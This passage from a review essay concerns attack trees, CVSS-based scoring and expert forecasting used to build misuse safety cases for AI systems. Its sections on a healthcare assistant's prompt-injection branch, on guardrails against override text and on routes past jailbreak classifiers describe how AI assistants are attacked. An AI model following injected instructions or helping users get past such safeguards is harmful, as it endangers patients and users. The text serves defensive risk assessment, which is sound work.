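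The most detailed published example for a system built on a language model is *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, by Nagaraja and Bahsi, from March 2026. They analyze a healthcare assistant that is a representative design rather than a deployed product. Patients and clinicians type questions into a web application. An orchestrator, the software that plans each task, then calls on the language model, patient records and outside tools such as translators. Nagaraja and Bahsi want to help developers choose defenses early in the design, before there is a system to test.

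They build a separate tree for each of three goals:

- **Intervening in medical procedures**, for instance by making the assistant give unsafe advice (five main branches).
- **Leaking patient records** (three branches).
- **Disrupting access** to the records or the assistant (seven branches).

Each tree separates preconditions, which the attacker must meet before the attack can begin, from execution, which is the attack itself. In prompt injection, an attacker slips instructions into the text that the model reads to make it do what the attacker wants. The precondition is some control over that text, which the attacker could gain by hijacking a clinician's account, and the execution is writing and delivering the malicious instructions. Any one of several preconditions is enough, so they sit under an OR node. An ordered AND joins that node to the execution, which has to come afterwards.

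This split makes it easier to see what a defense is for. Stronger logins make the foothold harder to get, while prompt filters make it harder to use. The split also lets an analyst reuse work, since prompt injection appears in all three trees.

Most attackers in these trees are outsiders breaking into someone else's system. The closest match to misuse is a precondition called "malicious user", an authorized person who deliberately enters harmful prompts. Where anyone can open an account, as with the hosted assistant in the running example, this precondition is easy to meet, so a misuse tree would depend mostly on the execution side.

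### How the scores work

The leaf values come from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate flaws in software. Nagaraja and Bahsi use version 3.1, in which the exploitability of a flaw is

E = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

A higher score means an easier attack. Each of the four factors takes one of a few fixed weights:

| Factor | What it rates | Weights |
|---|---|---|
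| AV, attack vector | How close the attacker must be | network 0.85, adjacent 0.62, local 0.55, physical 0.2 |
| AC, attack complexity | Whether the attack needs special conditions | low 0.77, high 0.44 |
| PR, privileges required | What access the attacker needs beforehand | none 0.85, low 0.62, high 0.27 |
| UI, user interaction | Whether a legitimate user must do something | none 0.85, required 0.62 |

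An attack that anyone can carry out over the internet, with no special conditions and no help from a user, scores 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89.

To score a leaf, Nagaraja and Bahsi look for a published vulnerability that resembles the step and copy its ratings. If several fit, they use the most exploitable one, and if none fits, they adapt the ratings of a similar flaw. A reviewer can therefore look up the public record behind each value. But the record describes a flaw in another product, so it indicates how easy an attack would be if the assistant had a comparable flaw, not whether the assistant has one.

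They then calculate scores up the tree. An OR node gets the highest score among its children, because the attacker picks the easiest option, and an AND node gets the lowest, because the hardest step determines the difficulty. A whole path gets the lower of its precondition score and its execution score. This is the same calculation as for the lowest skill an attacker needs, with the scale reversed, so a step that appears twice causes no error. However, the length of an attack doesn't affect its score, so a sequence of five steps that each score 2.22 gets the same score as one such step.

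Nagaraja and Bahsi also reason that a fragile foothold makes the next step harder, so they replace the complexity rating of a path's execution with the rating that most of its preconditions have. If low and high are tied, they rate the execution's complexity as high.

Severity affects the score only at the root, where it adds 3.60 to the exploitability of each of the three goals. The sum is rounded up to one decimal place, so an exploitability of 3.89 gives a score of 7.5 out of 10, which CVSS classes as high.

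### The prompt-injection branch

The branch for prompt injection against medical procedures has five preconditions. Nagaraja and Bahsi score each of them with and without defenses:

| Precondition | Complexity before | Score before | Defense | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hijack a user's account | low | 2.84 | multi-factor login and short-lived sessions | 0.71 |
| Hijack a user's computer | low | 3.89 | sessions that work only on approved devices | 1.62 |
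| Be a malicious user | low | 2.84 | narrower permissions | 1.23 |
| Steal an access key | low | 2.07 | limits on what each key can do | 0.90 |
| Intercept web traffic | high | 2.22 | stricter encryption | 1.62 |

Before any defenses, the easiest precondition scores 3.89. Four of the five have low complexity, so the execution also counts as low and scores 3.89, and so does the path. The scores for different sets of defenses are as follows:

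| Defenses | Preconditions | Execution | Path | Score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.89 | 3.89 | 3.89 | 7.5 |
| Approved devices only | 2.84 | 3.89 | 2.84 | 6.5 |
| Guardrails on execution | 3.89 | 2.22 | 2.22 | 5.9 |
| All preconditions hardened | 1.62 | 2.22 | 1.62 | 5.3 |
| All preconditions hardened, plus human approval | 1.62 | 1.62 | 1.62 | 5.3 |

The guardrails rewrite prompts into a standard form, keep instructions separate from data, and filter out text that tries to override the assistant's rules. They raise the complexity of the execution from low to high, which replaces 0.77 with 0.44 in the formula and lowers the path's score from 3.89 to 2.22. Hardening all the preconditions instead lowers the path's score to 1.62, the score of the easiest option left to the attacker.

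The last two rows could help with planning a budget. Requiring a person to approve high-impact actions has the highest cost level on Nagaraja and Bahsi's four-point scale, but it doesn't lower the path score once the preconditions are hard to meet. They still consider it useful as a last resort. In a different branch, where attackers manipulate the orchestrator, controls on execution alone lower the path score to 1.62, so the best place to spend money differs between branches.

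However, the fall to 2.22 is based on an assumption about guardrails, and Nagaraja and Bahsi did not test any. Because complexity can only be rated low or high, a filter that stops a tenth of malicious prompts and one that stops nearly all of them could both justify raising the rating to high, and adding another filter would not raise it further. In a misuse safety case, the difference between the weaker and the stronger filter might decide whether the developer can release the model.

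### Scores that barely differ

Before any defenses, 13 of the 15 main branches score exactly 7.5. Nagaraja and Bahsi call this concentration "striking". They attribute it to focusing on attacks that are easy to carry out over a network and to giving each goal one severe kind of harm, which always adds 3.60 to the score.

Such clustering is also likely because the formula can't produce a value above 3.89 and every OR node takes the value of its highest child. A branch reaches the maximum as soon as it has one very easy precondition and one very easy way to carry out the attack, so more branches are likely to reach it as analysts add alternatives. Bahar and Wazan had found that CVSS hardly distinguishes between individual attacks on language models. Nagaraja and Bahsi knew of this work and expected that scoring whole paths would separate the attacks better, but in the undefended trees it mostly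 didn't.

Monitoring does not change the score. Nagaraja and Bahsi argue that alerts, logs and audits limit the damage but do not make a single successful attack harder. Prompt monitoring therefore leaves the malicious user at 2.84, while narrower permissions lower that score to 1.23. Leaving monitoring out of the score is reasonable for an attack that needs to work only once. In the running example, however, the user needs two harmful answers, and a developer who notices the first request may close the account before the second. Opening another account would take the user five more days, but the CVSS score would be the same with or without the ban. Ignoring monitoring is at least cautious, because it makes the system look easier to attack than it is, but a developer who chose defenses by their effect on the score would never choose monitoring.

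### When an extra option lowers the score

The rule about complexity can make a system look safer than it is. Suppose an attack has one precondition, a foothold, and that getting the foothold and executing the attack are both as easy as the scale allows. The analyst then finds a second way to get the foothold, which has high complexity and scores 2.22.

| | One easy precondition | Easy precondition plus a hard alternative |
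|---|---|---|
| Precondition score | 3.89 | max(3.89, 2.22) = 3.89 |
| Complexity ratings | low | low and high, a tie |
| Complexity of the execution | low | high |
| Execution score | 3.89 | 2.22 |
| Path score | 3.89 | 2.22 |

The attacker has gained an option and can still do what worked before, yet the path score has fallen as much as it did when the healthcare assistant got guardrails. The cautious default would be low, because high complexity means a harder attack and a lower exploitability score, but Nagaraja and Bahsi describe the default to high as "conservative". Changing the default wouldn't be enough, because with two hard alternatives the majority would be high without a tie.

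A reviewer therefore can't tell whether an incomplete tree makes the score too high or too low, as they could with lowest costs. A developer could even improve the score by listing far-fetched ways to get a foothold.

The same thing can happen in the prompt-injection branch. If the developer restricts sessions to approved devices, the path scores 2.84. Suppose the developer also introduces short-lived sessions, which make a stolen session harder to exploit. Three of the five preconditions now have high complexity, so the execution score drops to 2.22 and the path score with it. But a malicious user doesn't need to steal a session and can enter the same prompts as before, so for that user the path should still score 2.84.

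Nagaraja and Bahsi reason that "a harder-to-achieve foothold typically yields a less permissive environment". This may be true of an attacker who uses the hard foothold, but the attacker chooses which one to use. An analyst could avoid the problem by scoring each precondition together with the execution that follows it and taking the highest result, which is 3.89 in the small example.

The rule doesn't lower any of the path scores that Nagaraja and Bahsi report. None of their undefended branches has a majority of high-complexity preconditions. In the scenarios where defenses make most preconditions highly complex, the preconditions already score 1.62, which is no higher than the execution score. The error would matter to someone who applied the method to another system or tried other combinations of defenses.

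Nagaraja and Bahsi acknowledge that equal scores do not mean equal risks. They call the scores "primarily a ranking and comparison tool" and say that the change in a score when a defense is added matters more than its absolute value. They also point out that the trees contain information the scores lack. Prompt injection and attacks on the orchestrator both score 7.5, but the trees show that prompt injection stems mainly from users' devices and weak guardrails, and attacks on the orchestrator from missing integrity checks.

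This is a fair answer to the complaint about clustering, at least for comparing defenses on one path. It is a weaker answer for ranking the undefended attacks, since 13 of them are tied. It also doesn't justify the complexity rule, which distorts the comparisons the scores are meant for. Even if that rule were fixed, a developer who has to show that an attack would take at least 30 days could not use a score of 1.62, because CVSS doesn't convert exploitability into days.

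## Experiments on whether tree builders find the attacks

A tree with accurate leaf values can still give the wrong result at the root if its builders missed a route. In the running example, a user who needs only one account gets both kinds of harmful help with probability 0.01. Suppose that a partner company also offers the model on its own website, with weaker safeguards, and that the tree omits this route, which works with probability 0.05. If the two routes are independent, at least one works with probability 1 − 0.99 × 0.95 = 0.0595, almost six times the calculated figure. Better safeguards that halved the known route's probability to 0.005 would only reduce the true total to about 0.055.

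As with the attacker's lowest cost, omitting an alternative route can only make the system look safer than it is. But if the builders forget a step that the attacker needs, or a defense that works, the attack looks easier than it is. A developer who wants to show that a system is safe therefore has much more reason to look for forgotten steps and defenses, since each one improves the result, than for forgotten routes.

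### People who build and read trees

*Experimental comparison of attack trees and misuse cases for security threat identification* (Opdahl and Sindre, 2009) compares how many threats people find with each technique. A misuse case is a diagram that shows how someone could abuse a system's functions. In two experiments, with 28 and 35 participants, each person worked alone on two tasks, one with each technique. The order varied so that practice would not favor either technique. Participants found more threats with attack trees, especially when they started without a ready-made diagram of the system's functions.

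These participants were students. *Comparing attack trees and misuse cases in an industrial setting* (Karpati, Redda and colleagues, 2014) repeated the comparison with practitioners, who also found more threats with attack trees. *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models for security threat validation* (2024) notes that one of the differences in this work was not statistically significant.

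The results are a reason to prefer attack trees to misuse cases, but they are weak evidence that the trees are complete. The researchers counted the threats that participants found but had no full list of the threats that existed, so they could not tell how many threats the participants missed.

A reviewer who misreads a tree is unlikely to notice what it lacks. Broccia, ter Beek and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Understandability and Acceptance of Attack-Defense Trees for Modelling Security Requirements*, ran the first experiment on how well people understand attack-defense trees. The 25 participants were students, professors and researchers, and 80% had no previous training in the trees. They watched a video and then did three kinds of task online:

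| Task | Average share correct |
|---|---|
| Answer yes-or-no questions about trees for familiar attacks | 0.907 |
| Judge true-or-false statements about abstract trees | 0.783 |
| Add to a tree or change it, following instructions | 0.613 |

Guessing would score about 0.5 on the first two tasks, so 0.783 is only about 0.28 above chance. Broccia and colleagues had set 0.6 as a sufficient score. The overall average of 0.768 was significantly higher, but the average for changing trees was not, and at least one participant got none of the nine changes right.

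The trees were small and showed everyday crimes: attacking a bank account, opening a safe and burgling a house. Of the three tasks, changing a tree is the closest to repairing an incomplete one. Participants found this task hard even though the instructions described what to add. The experiment did not test whether they would have noticed the omission themselves. Broccia and colleagues caution that the online editor may have affected the scores, and that the participants, who came from universities and research institutes, may not represent everyone who uses such trees.

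### Trees written by language models

The most thorough comparison of language models with experts comes from the car industry, where regulations require manufacturers to do threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA). *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes DefenseWeaver, a system that builds attack trees. An engineer enters a component's hardware, software versions and connections, along with the attacker's goal and starting point. The system then builds the tree using a version of GPT-4 that Yang and colleagues had trained further on more than 1,000 partial trees from experts.

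Seven security professionals built their own trees for four car components, a drone and a ship's navigation system. At least four weeks later, they scored DefenseWeaver's trees and one another's from 1 to 4. They did not know that a language model had written any of the trees.

| Quality | DefenseWeaver | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 3.62 | 3.43 |
| Lack of redundancy | 3.67 | 3.70 |
| Novelty | 2.73 | 1.33 |
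| Detail | 3.88 | 2.74 |
| Fit with the actual system | 3.71 | 2.58 |

The gap in novelty suggests that experts fall back on attacks they already know. For example, they treated two cars' door controllers as too similar and missed a route through a debugging port that only the second car's gateway had. DefenseWeaver included the port, and Yang and colleagues confirmed the route with a penetration test, in which testers carry out the attack. Such tests confirmed 11 of DefenseWeaver's routes across the four cars.

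The penetration tests are better evidence than the ratings, because whether an attack works doesn't depend on a reviewer's opinion. They show that the listed routes are real, but not how many others are missing. The drone and the ship provided a small test of completeness. Earlier studies had reported two attacks on each, and DefenseWeaver reproduced all four, but GPT-4's training data may have included those studies.

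The experts also worked quickly, taking an average of 36 minutes per tree, whereas the team that modeled the cash machine spent six days on its tree. DefenseWeaver, which took less than half a minute per tree, has therefore beaten only experts' quick drafts, a lower standard than a safety case needs.

Other studies have been less favorable to language models. *A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools* (Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues, 2025) compared 56 threat models from six tools with the work of human analysts. The tools did poorly, particularly on threats that take an expert to find. In *Cybersecurity AI* (2026), language models found 70% to 90% of the key nodes in one expert's attack graphs for five exercises, but often missed finer details. DefenseWeaver may have done better because it was given detailed input and trained on experts' trees.

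An expert's tree is an unreliable standard for grading other trees if the expert missed an attack. In *GARAGE*, Pi, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead used documented attacks on four cars as the standard. They reconstructed each attack from technical reports, removed it from the material that the language models could search, and hid the make of the car. Eight models then tried each case ten times. The attack routes from the three proprietary models averaged 59 out of 100 for feasibility, and those from the five open-weight models averaged 39.

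The models were good at the beginning and end of an attack and weak in the middle. Their answers were at least partly correct 95% of the time for getting into the car and 99% for affecting its functions, but only 15% for running the attacker's code, because that step depended on software specific to the car. A tree for the hosted assistant could have the same weakness, with a leaf for getting past the classifier but no mention of the jailbreak that works. This gap need not matter if the leaf's value comes from people attempting the step by any means they like, rather than from adding up the known methods, because the leaf then covers methods that nobody has listed.

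Both the 59 and the 15% depend on the judgement of Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which was also one of the eight models tested and came first. *ThreatForest* (Leo, Dykyi and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that language models used as judges tend to be lenient and to favor their own output. The tested models may also have memorized the attacks, since removing the search material altogether changed the scores by less than 1.2 points. All eight models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may fill more of the gaps.

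Leo and colleagues had language models build trees for seven software applications, with an average of 240 attack steps per application. A panel of language models rated the quality of the steps between 0.63 and 0.68 out of 1. The panel had no separate list of attacks, so it could not measure how many attacks the trees missed.

### Checking a tree against a model of the system

If an analyst can describe a system precisely, a computer can find attack routes that are missing from a tree. *Is my attack tree correct?* (Audinot, Pinchinat and Kordy, 2017) represents a system as a set of possible states and the moves between them. In the paper's example, a burglar wants to reach a safe in the second room of a building without being caught on camera. Each state records where the burglar is, which doors are locked, which keys the burglar has and whether the camera is on.

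Each node of the tree has a starting condition and an end condition in place of a short name. The root's might be "outside, with both doors locked" and "in the second room, undetected". The computer compares the paths that achieve a node's goal in the system with the paths that the node's children describe. There are four properties to check:

- **Meet:** at least one path is in both sets.
- **Under-Match:** every path that the children describe achieves the goal.
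- **Over-Match:** the children cover every path that achieves the goal.
- **Match:** the two sets are the same.

Over-Match is completeness for a single node. A defender needs it throughout the tree, while Under-Match is enough for someone who only wants to find a weakness. Audinot and colleagues expect Match to be rare in hand-built trees, because experts work from example scenarios and don't know everything about the system. In practice, such trees have the Meet property, which a tree can have even when many routes are missing.

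Their example adds a window in the roof. If every branch of a tree assumes that this window is closed, the tree has Under-Match, because its routes through the doors and the ordinary window lead to the safe. But the computer finds a path through the roof that no branch covers, so the tree fails Over-Match. This check is practical for OR nodes, where a missing alternative would be added, because its running time grows only polynomially with the size of the model. Some of the checks on AND nodes are NP-hard.

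Audinot and colleagues assume that someone has already built the model of the system. If the analyst left the roof window out of both the model and the tree, the tree would still pass. *Higher Order Model Checking in Isabelle for Human Centric Infrastructure Security* (2023) presents a computer-checked theorem that every attack possible in a system model has a valid attack tree. The analyst may not have drawn that tree, however, and the theorem doesn't cover attacks outside the model either.

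The developer of the hosted assistant can't model every possible jailbreak, but could model the accounts, the bans and the ways of reaching the AI model. The check would then find the route through the partner's website, if the system model includes that website. If the same people write the tree and the system model from memory, they may forget the partner in both. Building the system model from separate records, such as a list of every customer with an access key, would be safer.

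### Estimating how many routes are missing

A developer without a system model can ask two teams to list attack routes separately and then compare the lists. This resembles capture-recapture, in which biologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching and marking some animals, releasing them, and seeing how many marked ones turn up in a second catch.

Suppose one team finds 20 routes and another finds 15, with 10 on both lists. Together they have found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 routes. The second team found 10 of the first team's 20, or half. If it also found half of all the routes there are, the total is twice 15, or 30, so about five are missing. In general, if the teams find n₁ and n₂ routes with m in common, the estimated total is

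N = n₁ × n₂ / m

*The Undiscovered* (Geer, 2015) recommends a correction for small samples, (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1, which gives 29.5 here. The estimate is still rough. If the lists shared 8 routes instead of 10, the simple formula would give 37.5, and the estimated number of missing routes would rise from 5 to 10.5.

The teams also have to agree whether to count individual attack methods or every combination of them. In the earlier tree, which had ten parts and three ways to achieve each, forgetting a single method removes 19,683 of the 59,049 combinations, so counting methods is more sensible.

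Software engineers have used capture-recapture since at least 1993, when Vander Wiel and Votta applied it to faults that reviewers found in software designs. Geer proposed using it to estimate undiscovered vulnerabilities from three or more independent penetration tests of the same target. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment and Defect Data* (2014) gives four inspectors as the minimum for a suitable estimate.

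*Beyond Automation* (2026) provides real data for the formula. It compares 20 penetration testers who could use a language model with 20 who could not. The first group reported 104 different findings and the second 62, with 46 in common, for a total of 120. The formula gives 104 × 62 / 46 ≈ 140, so there would be about 20 more that neither group had found. The testers with a language model missed 16 of the second group's findings, 11 of which were of high or critical severity.

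The formula assumes that the first team finding a route doesn't change the second team's chance of finding it. This assumption fails when the teams think alike. Suppose there are 50 routes, but both teams specialize in jailbreaks, and neither considers the 20 routes that involve partner companies or stolen accounts. Among the other 30, the teams find 20 and 15, with 10 in common. The formula again gives 30 instead of 50, because the routes that neither team considers don't affect these counts.

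The estimate is also too low when some routes are harder to find than others, even if the teams work independently. Suppose there are 20 easy routes, each of which a team finds with probability 0.8, and 20 hard ones, each with probability 0.2. On average, each team finds 16 + 4 = 20 routes, and the lists have 12.8 + 0.8 = 13.6 in common. The estimate is then about 29, although there are 40 routes. Geer reports that Vander Wiel and Votta's remedy is to group faults that are about equally hard to find and make a separate estimate for each group. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) applies capture-recapture to software bugs and describes versions of the method for bugs that differ in difficulty and testers who differ in skill.

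The car study shows that experts can agree with one another and still miss an attack route. Yang and colleagues considered seven experts sufficient because the seventh expert's trees added nothing to those of the other six. An estimate based on such heavy overlap would probably have suggested that little was missing, yet the experts had overlooked the debugging port. Language models may have the same problem. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) cites a project that uses capture-recapture to estimate how complete language models' security audits are, but several audits by one model are likely to miss the same things.

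The estimate can also be too high if the teams divide the work between them and so find few of the same attacks. If they haven't divided the work, a high estimate is a good reason to keep looking, but a low one may only mean that the teams had similar ideas. A developer can make a low estimate more convincing by choosing teams with different backgrounds, such as jailbreak specialists and fraud investigators.

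Any estimate also goes out of date. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) notes that an estimate applies to code that stays the same, and may be of little use if developers add new faults quickly. An AI assistant changes whenever its developer updates the model or adds a partner, and users may discover new kinds of attack after launch.

Even a correct count of the missing routes doesn't show how much they matter. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (2026) makes this objection to counting software faults, because the decision to release a program depends on what will happen to its users. Suppose that five independent routes are missing from the running example. The true value at the root is about 0.015 instead of 0.01 if each route works with probability 0.001, and about 0.23 if each works with probability 0.05.

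## Expert judgement as a source of probabilities

Nobody has measured most of the probabilities that a misuse tree needs. If five routes are missing from the running example, the value at the root depends on whether each of them works with probability 0.001 or 0.05, and a developer usually has to ask experts which is closer. Their answer is an opinion that looks like a measurement, and a critic can fairly call it made up, but it is still useful evidence if the same kind of expert has been right about similar questions. There have been few checks of experts' accuracy on AI misuse, and the results so far are discouraging.

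### Questions that have an answer

An expert's estimate can be meaningless, rather than just inaccurate, if the question is underspecified. Kordy and colleagues showed for costs that a question must specify whose value it concerns, which value, and under what assumptions. A question about probability need not specify the player, because each side's chance follows from the other's: a defender who faces an attack that works 20% of the time stops it the other 80%. But it must state the independence assumption on which the bottom-up calculation relies.

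Suppose a developer asks two experts how likely a user is to get planning help past the safeguards (step b). One imagines a novice who tries once and answers 0.01. The other imagines a skilled user who keeps trying for a month and answers 0.5. Both may be right, but their average of 0.255 describes neither user. The developer could instead ask: "Of users with no security training who each spend up to 20 days trying, and whose accounts stay open, what share would get the planning help from the current version?" The question assumes accounts stay open because the tree multiplies this probability by the probability of keeping an account open.

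### From scenarios to a range of outcomes

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe a full procedure for getting such numbers from experts. They first choose scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, a target and a method of attack. Their lists for cyberattacks allow 560 combinations, so they keep a small set of plausible ones, most of which have precedents. They acknowledge that this favors familiar attacks over new ones.

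They then express the yearly harm in each scenario as a product:

harm = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per success

For example, if 100 attackers each try five times a year, succeed 2% of the time and do $50,000 of damage per success, the yearly harm is 100 × 5 × 0.02 × $50,000 = $500,000.

Murray and colleagues split the probability of success into steps until an expert can estimate each one. Splitting further can make the result worse. An expert who has seen many break-ins may have a good sense of how often a capable group gets into a network, but any list of specific ways to get in will leave some out.

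The next task is to estimate every factor for attackers without AI, using past incidents and published statistics. An outside specialist reviews the figures. To test this review, Murray and colleagues replaced three of the twelve probabilities in one scenario with false ones and rewrote the reasons to match:

| Step in a ransomware attack | Original | False value | Reviewer's reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
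| Run malicious code on the victim's computers | 50% | 85% | Probably a little high, maybe 60% |
| Gain administrator rights | 70% | 90% | A little high |
| Collect the victim's files | 90% | 25% | Unlikely to be a significant obstacle |

The reviewer objected to all three altered values, each time in the direction of the original. Murray and colleagues conclude that the process works, at least for cyberattacks. However, the test used only one reviewer, who knew that some values might be false and still called 85% only "a little high" when the original was 50%. A reviewer like this would probably catch a gross error but might not say how large it was.

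To estimate what AI adds, Murray and colleagues link each factor to a capability indicator, in practice a benchmark (a standard set of tasks for testing AI models). They rank the tasks by difficulty and pick about five. For each one, they ask the experts to suppose that it is the hardest task an AI model can solve more than nine times out of ten, and to estimate how likely an attacker with that model would be to complete the step. The answers give a curve relating benchmark performance to the probability of completing the step, so the developer can run the benchmark on a new model instead of convening the experts again.

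The experts answer under a protocol called IDEA, which stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate:

1. Each expert studies the material and makes first estimates alone, with written reasons.
2. The group discusses the estimates, especially those that differ most.
3. Each expert makes a second set of estimates and is free to keep the first.
4. The organizers combine the second set.

For each value, an expert gives the lowest plausible figure, the highest plausible figure, a best guess, and a confidence between 50% and 100% that the true value lies within the range. Asking for all four is meant to guard against overconfidence.

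A Monte Carlo simulation then combines the experts' ranges into a distribution of totals. A computer fits a curve to each expert's answers for each factor. It then repeatedly picks an expert at random, draws one value from each of that expert's curves, and combines the values into a total. A developer can use the resulting distribution to estimate, for instance, the chance that the yearly harm exceeds $1 million. Each total uses only one expert's values, so a pessimist's answers for some factors are not offset by an optimist's answers for others.

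The calculation uses AND and OR nodes, as in an attack tree, and adds a third kind called CHOICE. Any one option under a CHOICE node is enough, but the attacker can try only one. For example, a thief might send stolen data out over the network or have an insider carry it out on a USB stick, but trying either risks exposure and rules out the other.

Calculations like this often include a "leak" term, the probability that an attacker succeeds in a way the model leaves out. Murray and colleagues set it to zero for simplicity. In the earlier example of two independent branches, where at least one works with probability 0.28, a leak of 0.05 would raise the total to 1 − 0.72 × 0.95 ≈ 0.32. A developer who has estimated how many routes are missing could account for them with the leak term, although somebody would still have to judge how likely those routes are to succeed.

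### Nine models of cyberattacks

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied this procedure to nine scenarios. They grade attackers from OC1, for amateurs, to OC5, for the most capable states:

| Attacker | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| OC1 | Phishing |
| OC2 | Data theft with purchased passwords; stealing passwords to sell |
| OC3 | Flooding a service with traffic; ransomware against small companies; ransomware against large companies |
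| OC4 | Sabotage of small infrastructure sites; sabotage of large infrastructure sites |
| OC5 | Espionage |

They considered building a full attack tree for each scenario but decided against it, because an attack tree would describe one network and each of their models has to represent a whole class of targets, such as small companies. Data on particular networks is also scarce, and a detailed tree might need more estimates than experts could supply. They instead used the 14 tactics in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of attacker behavior. An attack succeeds only if every tactic in the scenario succeeds, so each model is in effect a small attack tree with a single AND node.

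Two of these objections are weaker for the hosted assistant, because its developer has a single service to describe and can collect data on it. The number of estimates is still a problem. The model of ransomware against small companies has ten factors and five levels of AI capability, so each expert had to give 50 best guesses, with ranges and reasons, in each of two rounds.

Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The nine covered only the small-company ransomware scenario. For the other eight scenarios, the estimates of what AI adds come from simulated experts, five copies of the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 that were each told to answer as a specialist with a particular background. One human expert checked these estimates for implausible values.

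The human experts disagreed most about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, and the disagreement grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. They disagreed less about probabilities, perhaps only because a probability can't exceed 1. Some experts also seemed careless or tired. One gave an estimate three times lower than the figure without AI, apparently having overlooked that figure, and another gave the same answer at all five levels of capability.

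Murray and colleagues also checked whether each expert gave wider ranges on questions where their best guess was far from the group's average. The correlation averaged 0.38 and varied from 0.08 to 0.8. For the experts at the low end, a narrow range was almost no sign that the others agreed. Even a high correlation wouldn't show that an expert was right, because the whole group could be far from the truth.

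The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the humans' on average and never differed by more than 15%. Their estimates of quantities were often lower, by as much as 70%. These differences compound because the estimates are multiplied together. If the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage were each 70% lower, the total would be about 97% lower (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027). In the one scenario that both groups estimated, the humans' figure for the increase in harm was in places more than ten times that of the simulated experts. A few very high values raised the humans' average above at least three quarters of the simulated outcomes.

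With the best AI models of October 2025, estimated harm rose in seven of the nine scenarios, most sharply for phishing by amateurs. It rose further for a hypothetical model that could solve every task in both benchmarks. The increase came mainly from more attackers or more damage in some scenarios, and from a higher chance of success in others.

In the espionage and large-company ransomware scenarios, by contrast, estimated harm fell when attackers had the AI models of October 2025. The simulated experts' written reasons mention that AI tools can mislead the people who use them. Murray and colleagues identify another cause in how the simulated experts set their ranges. For quantities, the procedure fits a curve whose average is

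(lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) / 6

Suppose the damage per attack without AI has a best guess of $0.2 million and a range from $0.1 million to $2 million. The average is (0.1 + 0.8 + 2) / 6 ≈ $0.48 million. A simulated expert raises the best guess to $0.25 million with AI but narrows the range to between $0.15 million and $0.35 million, and the average falls to $0.25 million. Estimated damage has almost halved even though the best guess went up. A reviewer who saw only the totals might conclude that AI makes these attackers less dangerous.

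Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures. They also assume that attackers can use all of the AI's capabilities, as if it had no safeguards. To account for safeguards, they suggest multiplying by the probability that an attacker gets past them. Their estimates omit this probability, which is what a developer most needs to establish in a safeguard argument.

### Checking forecasts against results

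Verendel (2009), in *Quantified Security is a Weak Hypothesis*, surveyed attempts between 1981 and 2008 to measure security and found that the validity of most methods was "strikingly unclear". The case reports on attack-defense trees fit that description, since only the cash-machine team compared a result with outside data. A reply on the Shostack + Friends Blog, *Is Quantified Security a Weak Hypothesis?*, objects that "security" is too broad to measure. Nobody can put a correct number on health as a whole, but doctors measure many aspects of it usefully, and the reply adds that many things are useful without being correct.

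This argument is a good defense of using rough numbers to decide which safeguard to improve first. It helps less in a safety case, where the developer has to be right that a risk is below a stated level.

Murray and colleagues argue that numbers at least make errors easier to find. If a model predicts that AI will multiply the damage from an attack by ten and the damage doesn't change, something in the model is probably wrong. A prediction that damage will increase "significantly" is much harder to refute. But they concede that real-world trends are difficult to interpret, because AI models and attacks both keep changing.

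Forecasts about biological risk have had some of the testing that Verendel found lacking. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. The question was how likely it is that humans will cause an epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000 people. The median experts' answers depended on what AI could do by then:

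| Assumption | Median expert forecast |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI and screening of genetic orders | 0.4% |

The last row combines protection against jailbreaks with a legal duty on companies that sell synthetic genetic material to screen their customers and orders. A developer controls only the jailbreak protection, so it can't claim credit for the whole reduction.

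Most experts in a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute did not expect AI to match the virologists on the test until after 2030. According to the institute, OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, within months of the forecasts.

In a later survey, the error went the other way. The nonprofit Active Site ran a randomized trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks related to making a virus. One group had the internet, and the other also had language models from mid-2025, some with their biological safeguards removed. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report what 77 forecasters had predicted about the share of novices who would complete all three core tasks:

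| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The difference between the two groups' results was not statistically significant, so the trial found no clear benefit from the language models. The median forecast for the group with language models was about five times too high. Virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, although they knew the most about the work. The survey included only 17 virologists, so their ranking is uncertain, but the result is a reason not to choose estimators for their technical knowledge alone.

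Across the two surveys, experts underestimated how well AI would do on a test but overestimated how much it would help novices, so it is hard to correct their forecasts with a simple rule. A safety case might use both kinds of forecast, one for the model's capabilities and one for what people achieve with it.

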